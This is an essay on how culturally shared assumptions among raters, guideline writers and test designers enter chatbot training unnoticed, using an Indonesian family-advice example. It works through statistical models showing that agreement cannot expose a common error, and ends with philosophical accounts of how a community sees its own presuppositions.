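# Culturally shared assumptions that disclosure and self-examination cannot reveal in the training of chatbots

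## Shared cultural assumptions and how they enter a chatbot's training

People decide much of what a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini treats as true, polite or acceptable. They wrote the text it learned from, they write the rules for its answers, and they judge samples of those answers during training. All of them have biases. Familiar ways for trainers to deal with theirs include stating their backgrounds, examining their own judgements, and pooling their verdicts with other people's. These measures suit biases that differ from one trainer to another. It is less clear how they help with a belief or value that nearly every trainer holds, because no colleague gives a different verdict and nothing looks like bias.

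Gareth Barkin, an American anthropologist who has studied Indonesia for more than 30 years, gives an example in The Jakarta Post. A friend in Indonesia asked ChatGPT, in Indonesian, about a difficult family dispute. ChatGPT replied in faultless Indonesian, advising him to put his own preferences first, speak directly, and consider cutting off relatives who did not respect his boundaries. Barkin regards this as American advice in Indonesian words. He argues that consensus and family harmony tend to matter more in Indonesian social life than one member's autonomy. The friend noticed the mismatch, but Barkin thinks many users would not.

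The episode led Barkin to question ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in both languages. His study appeared in the *International Review of Modern Sociology*, and his employer, the University of Puget Sound, gives its title as "Epistemological Persistence in Multilingual AI". When he asked about *pendidikan*, the Indonesian word for education, the answers centred on individual development, personal autonomy, critical thinking and preparation for the labour market. Ethical discipline, which Indonesian traditions of education have long emphasised, was largely missing. He also tried *malu*, which dictionaries translate as "shame" but anthropologists describe as closer to an awareness of one's place among other people. A person may feel malu after speaking out of turn in front of elders. The models included this social side when asked for a definition. When a scenario used the word without asking for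 a definition, all three described a private emotion, and one typical answer recommended self-reflection and confidence-building.

Barkin's newspaper account gives no number of prompts, no scoring method and no panel of Indonesian readers, so it is better treated as an illustration than as a measurement. But the malu result fits with more systematic work. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues observed that models often default to English-centric answers in other languages, and that stating the cultural context in the prompt makes the answers significantly more local. So the models probably had access to the Indonesian meaning of malu but did not use it by default. Users can correct this by adding context, but only if they notice that something is missing.

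### Shared assumptions and personal biases

A *shared assumption* is a belief, value or habit of judgement held by nearly everyone who supplies or checks the training judgements. A *personal bias* is a tendency in one trainer's judgements that the other trainers do not share.

Suppose ten raters (people whom a developer pays or recruits to judge or write chatbot answers) consider the Indonesian family dispute. One likes long answers, another marks them down, and a third has just quarrelled with her brother. These personal biases pull in different directions, so disagreement between the raters helps to expose them, and averaging shrinks them. But if all ten assume that an adult may break with relatives who treat him badly, nobody has a reason to raise that assumption, and averaging does not reduce it at all.

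Under this definition, a shared assumption can be true. Nearly all raters believe that drinking bleach is dangerous, and a chatbot's answers should reflect that. A shared assumption can also be non-Western. Barkin notes that the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen tend to recommend silence or indirect phrasing in a workplace disagreement, whereas Western models recommend direct correction in private.

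Factual beliefs, value rankings and habits of framing differ in what they can be checked against. A factual belief has a right answer even if nobody in the rater pool (all the raters from whom a developer draws its judgements) knows it. For example, American raters may automatically read "3/4" as the fourth of March, but in a letter from Jakarta it probably means the third of April. Someone can check this by looking up how Indonesians write dates.

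The advice to put one's own preferences ahead of the family's peace assumes that those preferences matter more. Philosophers disagree about whether such a ranking of values can be correct, and no instrument measures whether it is. Developers can use surveys to learn how a given population ranks the two, and so whose ranking the chatbot's answers resemble, but they can't determine from the results which ranking to adopt.

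People habitually frame a situation in ways that determine what they count as relevant, harmful or polite before they start weighing it. Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, describe an experiment in ten societies that shows this. In one story, a man pours insecticide into the local water supply. Some participants heard that he knew it was poison, others that he thought it was harmless, and they judged how badly he had acted. In Western societies, such as the Los Angeles sample, people treated a reasonable mistake as an almost complete excuse. In most of the other societies they did not, and in some they judged the mistaken man nearly or exactly as harshly as the deliberate poisoner. A pool of chatbot raters from Los Angeles would presumably agree that they should first ask what the man believed.

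Barrett and Saxe resist the broader conclusion that some cultures ignore other people's minds. Every society in the experiment accepted some reasons, including self-defence, as an excuse for striking a man. Differences between societies that depended on the scenario accounted for about twice as much variation as differences in how much weight they gave intention overall. The habit therefore concerns which intentions matter in which kinds of case, and is narrower than "Westerners care about intentions". Framings can be partly checked, because a chatbot can be factually wrong about what Indonesian speakers mean by malu. Its answer on whether an honest mistake should excuse a poisoning is harder to check, because that is not a matter of fact in the same way.

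### WEIRD societies

Most writers on this subject worry about people from Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic societies, which Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) called WEIRD in *The weirdest people in the world?* They criticised behavioural scientists for generalising about all people from this group. In leading psychology journals between 2003 and 2007, 96% of research subjects came from Western industrialised countries, which hold 12% of the world's population, and 68% came from the United States alone. When Henrich and colleagues gathered the available comparisons with other populations, on topics from fairness to moral reasoning, WEIRD subjects were often at the extreme end of the range. They expected a full count to find many similarities between populations too, but argued that studying one unusual group could not show which traits were universal. *Which Humans?*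 (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) brought the label into AI research, reporting that language models' performance on psychological tasks most resembles that of WEIRD people.

One of the better-supported differences concerns fairness with money. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a real sum with a stranger, and if the stranger rejects the offer, both get nothing. Players from industrialised societies, mostly students, typically offer 40% to 50% and often reject offers below about 30%. By the mid-1990s some researchers took this as evidence of a universal, evolved sense of fairness. Two coordinated projects then ran this game and related ones with thousands of randomly sampled people in 23 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. In some of the smallest societies, players made low offers and nobody rejected them. In the Dictator Game, where the second player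 cannot refuse, American adults made the highest average offer of 15 societies, nearly double that of the Hadza of Tanzania or the Tsimane of Bolivia. In almost half of the societies, people also rejected offers that were too generous, which undergraduates do not do.

The Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea made higher offers than Americans in the Ultimatum Game, so Americans were not unique on every measure. Players in different places may also understand the game differently, though that would be a cultural difference too. Real stakes, random sampling and several measures that point the same way still make the result fairly solid. People who grew up with the norm see an even split with a stranger as simply fair, so they would have little reason to list it among their biases.

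The Müller-Lyer illusion is the famous case, but a much less certain one. Two lines of equal length end in arrowheads, pointing outward on one and inward on the other, and one line looks longer. In the 1960s Segall, Campbell and Herskovits tested the illusion in a range of societies. American undergraduates needed one line to be about a fifth longer before the two looked equal, while for the San foragers of the Kalahari the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The usual explanation is that people who grow up among carpentered walls and corners learn to read the arrowheads as signs of depth. Henrich and colleagues gave this as their first example of how cultural variation might extend to basic perception.

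Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that the explanation is almost certainly false. Their evidence comes from several directions:

- Animals are susceptible too, including guppies from a tank that held only gravel and plants.
- Images of hills and vegetation contain the statistical pattern that would produce the illusion, and images with buildings contain no more of it.
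- Versions made of curves or dots, with no straight lines at all, still work.
- People feel the illusion by touch, and those blind from birth feel it as strongly as the sighted.
- Nine children in India, blind from early infancy with cataracts, all saw the illusion in every version within hours of first seeing clearly.

They also re-examined the old fieldwork. W. H. R. Rivers had reported in 1905 that the forest-dwelling Urali and Sholaga of India showed a *stronger* illusion than English participants. Segall's team had excluded many participants, more than half in some samples, and by the team's own account, including everyone moved the Zulu result closer to the Western ones.

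Henrich and co-authors had already objected in 2022 that the cataract study was tiny and its measure crude. Amir and Firestone reply that nine children out of nine is enough to show that the illusion can arise without years of looking at corners, and that seems right. Their case is strong against the idea that culture *creates* the illusion, but weaker against the possibility that its strength varies between populations, since Rivers's own groups differed. Meanwhile, the San result had become a standard example in textbooks and popular books. A profession can come to take claims about cultural difference for granted too, though this belief was factual, so new data could count against it.

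### Where human judgement enters training

Training starts with a *text corpus*, an enormous collection of writing from which a base model learns only to predict text. Nobody grades the model's opinions at this stage, but people wrote the sentences and engineers chose which sources to keep. According to Barkin, about 89.7% of the training text for Meta's LLaMA 2 was in English, and only about 5% of the data for LLaMA 3 was in other languages. He blames this imbalance for the advice his friend received. Adding more text in the local language would not by itself remove the problem, because local text has its own shared assumptions. *IndoBias* (Hanif, Azmi and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of bias for Indonesian languages and gives the example of a model that labelled the Korowai, a people of Papua, "lawless" and the Sundanese of western Java "law-abiding".

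Assumptions can also enter through *written guidelines or principles*. Developers tell raters what to count as helpful or harmful, and some also write principles for the model itself. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has published such a document, called a constitution. The company described it as "a crucial part of our model training process" in a statement quoted in ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. The constitution gives possible mistaken beliefs and flawed values in current models as a reason to keep humans able to correct them. But overseers correct what they recognise as a mistake, and an assumption they share will look to them like good sense.

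For *demonstrations*, raters write example answers and the developer trains the system to imitate them. A rater who answers the family question has to decide whether to mention the grandparents, suggest a mediator, or treat leaving as an option. Most of these decisions are about how to frame the problem, and the rater may not realize they are making them.

*Preference ratings* ask for less. A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. *Preference training* then adjusts the model so that it produces the answers that raters, or a model imitating them, prefer. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Typically the developer first fits a second model, the reward model, which assigns each answer a score $r$ so that the scores reproduce the raters' choices:

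$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If raters split 60 to 40 over two answers, the gap between the two answers' fitted scores is about 0.4, and if they split 95 to 5, it is about 2.9. The chatbot then learns to produce high-scoring answers. So the training signal is clearest on points where raters hardly disagree, whether they agree because the answer is right or because they all grew up with the same idea of a family.

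The usual precautions at this stage do not address shared cultural assumptions. *IndoPref* (2025), a set of preference ratings for Indonesian, anonymised and shuffled the competing answers to reduce rater bias. This stops raters from favouring a known system or whichever answer comes first, whatever their culture. Fluent native speakers wrote all 522 prompts, which brought in a local perspective, but language models generated the candidate answers. If every candidate tells the user to set boundaries with his family, the rater can choose the most tactful version but cannot vote for different advice.

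Because human rating is slow and expensive, developers also use *AI graders*, models that compare answers in place of human raters, often using written principles. AI graders can rate more answers, and more consistently, but they are not independent of the models they grade because both are trained on the same kinds of text, guidelines and ratings.

The last stage is *evaluation*. People choose the test questions and decide which answers count as correct, so an assumption in the answer key will reward the same assumption in the chatbot. *Location Not Found*, by Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, tests for one version of this with 2,156 questions in 12 languages about facts that depend on place, such as laws, dates and measurements. The questions give no hint of the place, so the answer reveals which country the model takes as its default. The test works because each country's law is on record.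 There is no such record of how people rank family harmony against personal freedom, so a tester has to ask them.

Cultural assumptions can enter training in so many ways that Barkin's example cannot show which one produced the advice. The source could have been English text, raters who found that answer the most supportive, or a guideline that equates good advice with respect for the user's autonomy.

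### Disclosure and self-examination

Two remedies come from the social sciences. In *disclosure*, trainers state their background or interests so that others can allow for them. Researchers often do this in a positionality statement, which describes the social position and experience from which they judge. In *self-examination*, which social scientists call reflexivity, trainers look for what is biasing their own judgement.

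Disclosure and self-examination probably work mainly on differences between trainers. A disclosure is informative only to a reader who can compare it with something else. If a rater states that she is a graduate from Ohio, a colleague with the same background learns nothing about how to adjust the rater's scores. To examine herself, a rater needs some idea of which assumptions to check, and people get most of these ideas from disagreements they have had. A rater who has often argued about politics knows to check her political views. But she may never have met anyone who thought that a grown man should ask his uncles before he changes jobs, so she may not think to check her assumption that the decision is his alone.

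The suspicion is plausible but unproven. An Indonesian reader might learn a good deal from the statement about Ohio, but disclosure would then help only because an outsider read it. Insiders can evidently detect some shared assumptions too, once they have outside evidence. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan worked at a Canadian university, inside the sort of society they described as peculiar, and they found the peculiarity by comparing its results with data from elsewhere. It is harder to defend the claim that insiders can detect shared assumptions without such evidence, by introspection or by declaring who they are.

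## Why agreement within one population can hide a common error

A simple statistical model shows why disclosure and self-examination might deal only with differences between trainers. Suppose a developer asks raters from one country to estimate what percentage of adults in Jakarta would find a certain chatbot reply rude. This question has a right answer, which a good survey in Jakarta could find. Each rater's estimate is the sum of four parts:

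$$\text{judgement} = \text{truth} + \text{shared shift} + \text{personal bias} + \text{noise}$$

The *shared shift* is the difference between the whole rater pool's average estimate and the truth. If people in the raters' country rarely take bluntness as rude, the pool's average estimate of how rude a blunt reply is will be too low. A rater's personal bias is how far above or below the pool's average her estimates usually fall, and noise is whatever would change if she judged the same reply again next week. Personal biases average zero over the pool by definition, because any average lean in the pool counts as part of the shared shift.

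As the developer adds raters, the personal biases and the noise cancel out, and the average settles on the truth plus the shared shift.

### A worked example

Suppose the true value is 40%, the shared shift is −15 points, and there is no noise. Three raters with personal biases of +6, −2 and −4 points answer 31%, 23% and 21%, which average 25%.

Now suppose each rater examines herself honestly and corrects perfectly for her personal bias. The first takes off 6 points, the second adds 2 and the third adds 4. All three now agree on 25, which is 15 points too low. The first rater had been the closest to the truth, with an error of 9, and her correction took her further away.

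A rater with a bias of +6 could compare her answers with her colleagues', but that would only show her distance from their average. The ratings contain the sum of the truth and the shared shift, and nobody can separate the two from the ratings alone. A truth of 40 with a shift of −15 produces the same answers as a truth of 25 with no shift, where the consensus is right.

The model assumes one of its own conclusions, that when raters honestly correct their judgments, they remove their personal bias but leave the shared shift in place. A rater who has lived in Jakarta might correct for the shift too. Experiments would have to measure how often raters do this without outside evidence.

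Suppose the developer then asks a panel from another country, whose shared shift of −5 gives an average of 35. The 10-point gap proves that at least one panel has a shift, since two panels without one would both average 40. But the developer, who doesn't know the truth, would see the same 25 and 35 if the first panel were exactly right and the second 10 points too high, or if the truth were 30 and each panel were off by 5. So the gap does not show how large the first panel's error is or which panel is nearer the truth.

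Preference training mostly uses choices between two answers rather than numerical ratings, but a shift in raters' judgement can bias these choices too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) works this out for a different cause: raters whose judgement changes under distressing working conditions. The paper presents the effect as a hypothesis and does not measure it. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the choices come from affected raters, whose probability of preferring answer A is $\delta$ higher than usual. The pool's overall preference for A rises by $f\delta$. If 20% of choices are affected and $\delta$ is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and the gap between the two answers' fitted reward scores goes from 0 to about 0.12.

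A cultural assumption affects nearly every rater, so $f$ is close to 1 and almost nothing dilutes the shift. The same 15 points would turn the even split into 65 to 35 and open a score gap of about 0.6. Training the chatbot to maximise the score can then enlarge the effect. In the idealised case that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk analyse, a change of $\Delta r$ in the score gap multiplies the odds of the chatbot producing A instead of B by $e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its starting point. If $\lambda = 0.5$, a gap of 0.6 would more than triple the odds.

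### Agreement as a measure of quality

Researchers often judge the quality of ratings by *inter-rater agreement*, which measures how closely raters' judgements of the same item match. Agreement can rise when the raters' judgements all shift in the same direction.

Take many replies instead of one. The truth varies from reply to reply with a variance of 4, each rater adds noise with a variance of 2, and there are no personal biases and no shared shift. Agreement here means the correlation between two raters' judgements, which is the variance they have in common divided by the total variance of one rater's judgements. That is 4/6, or 0.67. Now add a shared shift that also varies from reply to reply, independently of the truth, with a variance of 4. The raters now have 8 units of variance in common out of 10, so their agreement rises to 0.80. Meanwhile their judgements have become a worse guide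 to the truth:

| | No shared shift | Shared shift with variance 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two raters | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Variance in the truth explained by one rater | 67% | 40% |
| Variance in the truth explained by a perfect average of endless raters | 100% | 50% |

A manager who saw only the first row would prefer the second set of ratings.

Raters can agree closely and still share a large error. If a shared assumption lowers every rating by exactly 15 points, the correlation between raters does not change, although every judgement is 15 points too low. A shared assumption need not raise agreement, and would lower it if it made raters overlook real differences between replies.

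In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), Artstein and Poesio described agreement as a prerequisite for valid data but warned that it "cannot ensure validity", because two observers of the same event may share a prejudice and both be wrong. Artstein (2012) illustrated the point in lecture slides with a thermometer that is reliable but wrongly calibrated.

The usual corrections for chance do not solve this. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach if each picked categories at random in their own usual proportions. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information, and agree on 70. Chance alone would produce 54 agreements, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. This adjusts for lucky matches, but if two raters match because they grew up with the same idea of rudeness,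 the match still counts as genuine agreement.

Researchers rely on agreement partly because, as Krippendorff points out in *Intercoder agreement with ATLAS.ti*, they rarely have a standard against which to test accuracy. He recommends checking instead whether different people with the same instructions produce the same data, which is a sensible test of whether the instructions are clear.

Even when a project has an answer key, the key may come from people much like the raters. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether AI judges favour particular models, used three in-house raters for each answer. The researchers removed raters who repeatedly failed attention checks, and found that all three raters agreed 81% of the time. They also compared ratings of 210 answers with "gold" labels written by a separate team with more expertise and more training on the guidelines, and found an average accuracy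 of 91%. They reasonably concluded that their raters understood the guidelines well. But an assumption in the guidelines, or one that both teams held, could have passed all three checks. A developer that hires only raters who agree with its own researchers could miss shared assumptions in the same way.

*COBIAS* (2024), a project on tests for bias in language models, shows how much agreement can depend on who the raters are. The first group judged whether added context was relevant and had a kappa of −0.08, meaning no systematic agreement. New raters, who worked in human-computer interaction and had similar calibration, reached 0.71. One lenient rater in the first group, who said yes to 95.8% of the items, probably explains part of the difference. The new raters may also have judged better, or they may have shared a professional habit. Without an answer key, the two kappas can't show which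 group was more often right.

### How many independent raters a pool is worth

Statisticians can express the damage from shared errors as a loss of raters. Let $s^2$ be the variance of one rater's error across items, and $r$ the correlation between two raters' errors. Averaging $n$ raters adds up $n$ variances of $s^2$ and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $rs^2$, and divides the total by $n^2$. The variance of their average error is therefore

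$$s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

The second term shrinks as $n$ grows, but the first does not. Dividing $s^2$ by this variance gives the *effective number* of raters, meaning the number of independent raters whose average would be equally precise:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

At $r = 0.3$, ten raters are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to about 3.3. No pool, however large, can exceed the equivalent of $1/r$ independent raters. In the example with the table, the shared shift made up 4 of the 6 units of error variance, so $r$ was 0.67 and an unlimited number of raters was equivalent to 1.5 independent ones. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derives limits of this kind for information sources in general, focusing mainly on errors that follow a joint normal distribution.

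These formulas leave out any part of the shift that is the same on every item, because a constant adds nothing to the variance. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk likewise distinguish correlated errors, which make the pool's average less precise, from a consistent shift, which moves the average itself even if the raters' remaining errors are independent. They calculate that 1,000 raters working in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, are worth about 48 independent raters. This assumes that the clusters are independent of each other. If the same correlation ran through the whole pool, as it might with a cultural assumption, the 1,000 raters would be worth about 10. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also note that nobody has directly measured the correlation among the raters used in preference training, so figures such as 0.1 and 0.3 are illustrations.

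Researchers have measured shared errors among AI graders. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority verdict of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs; if their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, and *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, applied the same formula to other panels.

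| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: models from seven companies | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE*: judge set-ups | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The three most capable models in the table come from three different companies, yet their errors were the most alike. Ignoring such overlap can change a result. In up to 28% of the comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, the difference between two systems was significant when the test treated every judge's vote as independent, but not when it allowed for shared errors.

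The effective number of independent judges is a poor guide to which panel to use. On 400 test pairs, the three capable models reached 93.3% accuracy by majority vote, while a mixed panel of eleven models, equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, reached 91.5%. The *SynthAVE* panel did better than any of its members alone.

Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, about twice the figure for the nine AI judges. This does not show that people share fewer assumptions than models do, because the study's answer key was the majority verdict of the same people. Any mistake that most of them shared was therefore scored as correct.

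### Models that infer accuracy from agreement

A developer can try to improve on a plain average by giving more weight to better raters, but without an answer key it needs another way to identify them. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed a method for patient records, where observers make mistakes and the true value may be unavailable. The calculation can start with the majority vote as a first guess at the answers. It then estimates how often each rater departs from those answers, re-estimates the answers with more weight on the reliable raters, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

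The method requires raters' errors to be independent once the true answer is fixed. If a reply is rude, one rater's failure to see it should not make another's failure more likely. A shared assumption breaks this condition. Suppose four insiders and one outsider label ten replies as rude or polite. The outsider is right about all ten, while the insiders are right about seven and make the same mistake on the other three. The majority vote matches the insiders' labels every time, so the method estimates their accuracy at 100% and the outsider's at 70%, the reverse of the truth. In the next round the outsider's votes count for less, and nothing in the data corrects the estimates.

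The method might do better with more outsiders, or with insiders who disagreed more with each other, and it is useful for spotting people who answer at random. In Kohli's tests with AI judges, it did slightly worse than a majority vote on one dataset (70.7% against 72.0%) and slightly better on another (89.5% against 88.7%). Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy gained only 0.2 percentage points at most.

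Anthropologists have a similar method, and its inventors were clear about what kind of truth it finds. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, consider an ethnographer who knows neither the answers to her questions nor which informants know them. They define an informant's competence, $D$, as the probability that he knows an answer. If he doesn't, he guesses among $L$ options. Two informants then give the same answer with probability

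$$D_1D_2 + \frac{1-D_1D_2}{L}$$

Two people with a competence of 0.7 have about a 0.59 probability of giving the same answer to a question with five options. The ethnographer can estimate each person's competence from how often people's answers match, and then infer the most likely answers. The derivation assumes that everyone shares a single answer key, that people answer independently and that the questions are equally difficult.

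In this theory, the answer key is whatever the culture holds to be correct. Romney and colleagues cite fieldwork by Boster, who led Aguaruna informants through gardens and asked them to name each manioc plant. The informants who agreed most with the others also gave the most consistent answers when he repeated the test. Consensus is a good guide to plant names, because a plant's name is whatever people call it. If Boster had asked whether a plant was poisonous, estimating the answer from agreement would have given him the local belief, whether or not it was true. Romney and colleagues also warn that when answers do not fit the theory's assumptions, the informants may not share a culture. A chatbot developer who overlooked that possibility could mistake a rater with a different answer key for an incompetent one. For the same reason, weighting raters by consensus can suppress the views of minorities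 in the pool.

### Known answers, overlapping cultures and questions of value

A developer can partly solve the problem by including items with known answers. If the raters in the first example average 15 points too low on twenty replies that people in Jakarta have already judged, the developer has some reason to add 15 to their other estimates. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate AI judges' accuracy and identify their shared mistakes.

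But shared shifts vary from item to item. Raters who underestimate how much bluntness offends people in Jakarta might overestimate how much a question about religion offends them, and a correction learned from blunt replies would then make the ratings of religious questions less accurate. The known items therefore have to resemble the ones they are used to correct, and the developer already needs some idea of where its raters' assumptions lie to choose them well.

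Cultures also overlap. Many rater pools probably include someone who has lived abroad or grown up between two cultures, and who will vote against some of the common errors. But an outside panel will also share some of the insiders' assumptions. In the worked example, the insiders' shift of −15 could consist of 5 points that both panels share and 10 that only the insiders have, and comparing the panels would reveal only the 10. Two panels that agree may both be wrong, perhaps because both consist of educated city-dwellers who use chatbots. Panels from more varied populations make this less likely, but the truth may still lie outside the range of their answers.

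This argument assumes that the question has a correct answer. Some questions of value have no agreed right answer, such as how acceptable it is for a man to cut off his relatives, so there is no baseline from which to measure a population's shift. If one population averages 70 out of 100 and another 30, the numbers show only that they differ by 40 points. The developer can make the question factual by asking raters to predict what people in Jakarta would say, and then check their predictions, but it first has to decide that opinion in Jakarta is the one that should count.

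## Philosophical arguments on whether a community can see its own assumptions

The statistical model assumed that raters who honestly correct themselves remove their personal biases but leave the shared shift in place. Philosophers have given reasons to expect this. In 1868 Charles Sanders Peirce criticised Descartes's plan to begin philosophy by doubting everything. He wrote that people cannot drop their prejudices by following a maxim, because prejudices are "things which it does not occur to us can be questioned". Ketner (1973), in *An Emendation of R. G. Collingwood's Doctrine of Absolute Presuppositions*, links this to Peirce's theory that a person really doubts only when she sees two possible answers and thinks each has something in its favour. If so, telling a rater to examine her biases will do little about a belief to which she has never imagined an alternative.

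### Collingwood on absolute presuppositions

R. G. Collingwood, a British philosopher who also excavated Roman sites, gave a fuller account in *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940). Every question, he held, presupposes something. An archaeologist who asks whether a mark on a stone means "man" presupposes that the mark means something, and she can check this by asking whether it belongs to a piece of writing. Collingwood called a presupposition *relative* if it is also the answer to some other question. It is *absolute* if it gives rise to questions and is never the answer to one. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

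1. People examine a belief by treating it as a possible answer to a question and looking for evidence.
2. Every kind of inquiry has some presuppositions that give rise to its questions and never answer any of them.
3. So people engaged in the inquiry do not ordinarily examine those presuppositions.

Collingwood imagines asking a pathologist what causes some event in a disease. The pathologist names the cause and adds that everyone was sure there was one before anybody found it, because everything that happens has a cause. If you ask how he knows that everything has a cause, he will probably lose his temper, but if he stays calm he will say that people in his job take it for granted.

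A rater who compares replies to the Indonesian family dispute is in a similar position. She asks which reply would better help the man decide what to do. That question arises only if he is the one who should decide, and she could rate replies for years without having to say whether the decision is his.

Collingwood thought that people could examine their presuppositions better than they ordinarily do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robin George Collingwood* (2006) describes his method as working back from answers to the questions behind them, and from those questions to what they presuppose. Collingwood also suggested an experiment in which the analyst invites a well-trained specialist who is new to metaphysics to justify or abandon one presupposition after another. An angry refusal is the sign of an absolute presupposition. He thought that analysts were ultimately their own best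 subjects, though they would be strongly tempted to cheat.

Anger is an unreliable sign that a question has touched a shared assumption, since people also lose patience with tedious questions. But none of these methods needs a foreigner to ask the questions, and Collingwood believed that a determined insider could ask them.

### Gadamer on prejudices and what provokes them

Hans-Georg Gadamer, a German philosopher who drew on Collingwood's account of question and answer, was less hopeful about looking inward. By "prejudice" he meant any judgement that a person brings to a subject before examining it, and he thought that many prejudices were true and that nobody could understand anything without some. Gadamer, in *Truth and Method* (1960), argues as follows:

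1. While a prejudice is influencing someone's thinking, she does not regard it as a judgement at all.
2. She can suspend and test only what she recognises as a judgement.
3. She comes to recognise it when something provokes it, such as an old text that makes a claim of its own which she takes seriously.
4. So she cannot find the prejudice just by inspecting her own mind.

Gadamer's view comes close to the claim that only an outside perspective can reveal a community's assumptions, but his example of an encounter is a text handed down within a tradition, which may be the reader's own. A German who reads Luther encounters assumptions that differ from hers, though Luther is hardly a cultural outsider. Gadamer first wrote that only distance in time could separate true prejudices from false ones, but he later softened the sentence to allow for other kinds of distance.

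Many encounters with another way of thinking don't make people notice their own assumptions. An American rater who reads *malu* in an Indonesian message and finds "shame" in a dictionary doesn't notice that she has met a different way of thinking about embarrassment. To notice, she would have to be open to the possibility that the word means something else, and she has no particular reason to be. Jürgen Habermas raised a more political objection in the late 1960s. He argued that Gadamer trusted tradition too much, because power can shape both a tradition and the terms on which people discuss it, so even a sincere conversation may end in a distorted agreement. Raters who discuss a disputed item under guidelines their employer wrote are not having a free conversation either.

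### Longino on criticism within a community

Helen Longino, an American philosopher of science, applied a similar thought to research communities in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990). She was trying to explain how science could be objective if scientists' values influence what they count as evidence. Levisohn (2001) quotes her asking what then protects knowledge from being "the arbitrary expression of subjective desires". Her argument can be set out in four steps:

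1. Data support a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions about what the data are evidence of.
2. A community corrects its background assumptions when somebody challenges them.
3. If every member holds the same assumption, no member has occasion to challenge it.
4. So the assumption stays invisible until someone who does not hold it criticises it, for instance by explaining the same data without it.

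One of Longino's cases is the chipped stones that early humans left behind. Researchers who assumed that men's hunting drove human evolution took the stones for hunting weapons and butchering tools. Others, many of them women, later proposed that women had developed tools for gathering and preparing plants, which could also explain the stones. This rival explanation made the assumption about hunting visible but did not refute it, and Longino thought the stones alone could not decide between the two accounts.

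If 95% of chatbot raters choose reply A, that is evidence that A is more helpful only if we assume that raters and users share the same idea of help. Developers may find this assumption harder to notice if they think of preference ratings as neutral measurements. Science for the People's *The Deep Sociality of Science* argues that, in research generally, belief in value neutrality makes background assumptions invisible, and mainstream values then enter scientific practice unexamined.

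Longino did not think that any contact between different people would be enough. As Longino later put it, the interactions must not simply spread one person's subjectivity over everyone else. She set four conditions, which translate fairly easily to the training of chatbots:

- *Venues for criticism.* Critics need a recognised place to object. A rater who can only choose between two replies that both recommend setting boundaries does not have one.
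- *Uptake.* The community has to respond, and sometimes change its mind. A developer that collects objections from Jakarta and leaves its guidelines as they were does not meet this condition.
- *Public standards.* Critics and the people they criticise must accept some of the same standards, so that an objection can count as relevant.
- *Equality of intellectual authority.* A view should not prevail because its holders are more numerous or more powerful. In the earlier example with four insiders and one outsider, weighting raters by consensus broke this condition, because the outsider lost influence for being right.

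These conditions also matter for people who already see the problem. In her dissertation, Solomon draws on Thomas Kuhn's work to make the point that professional hierarchies, as well as shared social assumptions, limit where criticism comes from in science. An Indonesian-born rater may notice at once that the advice is American and still follow the guidelines because she wants to keep her job. An analyst who saw only her ratings would think she shared the assumption.

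On Longino's account, a critic who makes a community's shared assumption visible must lack that assumption but may share almost everything else with the community, so the critic need not be a foreigner. She gives the example of Albert Einstein, who had studied the same physics as the people he disagreed with.

### Harding and standpoint theory

Sandra Harding, another American philosopher, went further and argued that some critics are better placed than others. In *Whose Science? Whose Knowledge?* (1991) she called for "strong objectivity", in contrast to the weaker kind that she thought scientists usually practise. Her argument begins much like the statistical one:

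1. Scientists try to remove bias by having other people repeat observations and check results.
2. This detects values and interests that differ among the people who do the checking, and misses those that they share.
3. Scientists come disproportionately from socially dominant groups, so some values of those groups survive the checks.
4. People whom the existing arrangements serve badly have less reason to accept these values, and more occasions to notice them.
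5. So researchers should begin their questions from those people's lives, and should study their own assumptions as critically as they study anything else.

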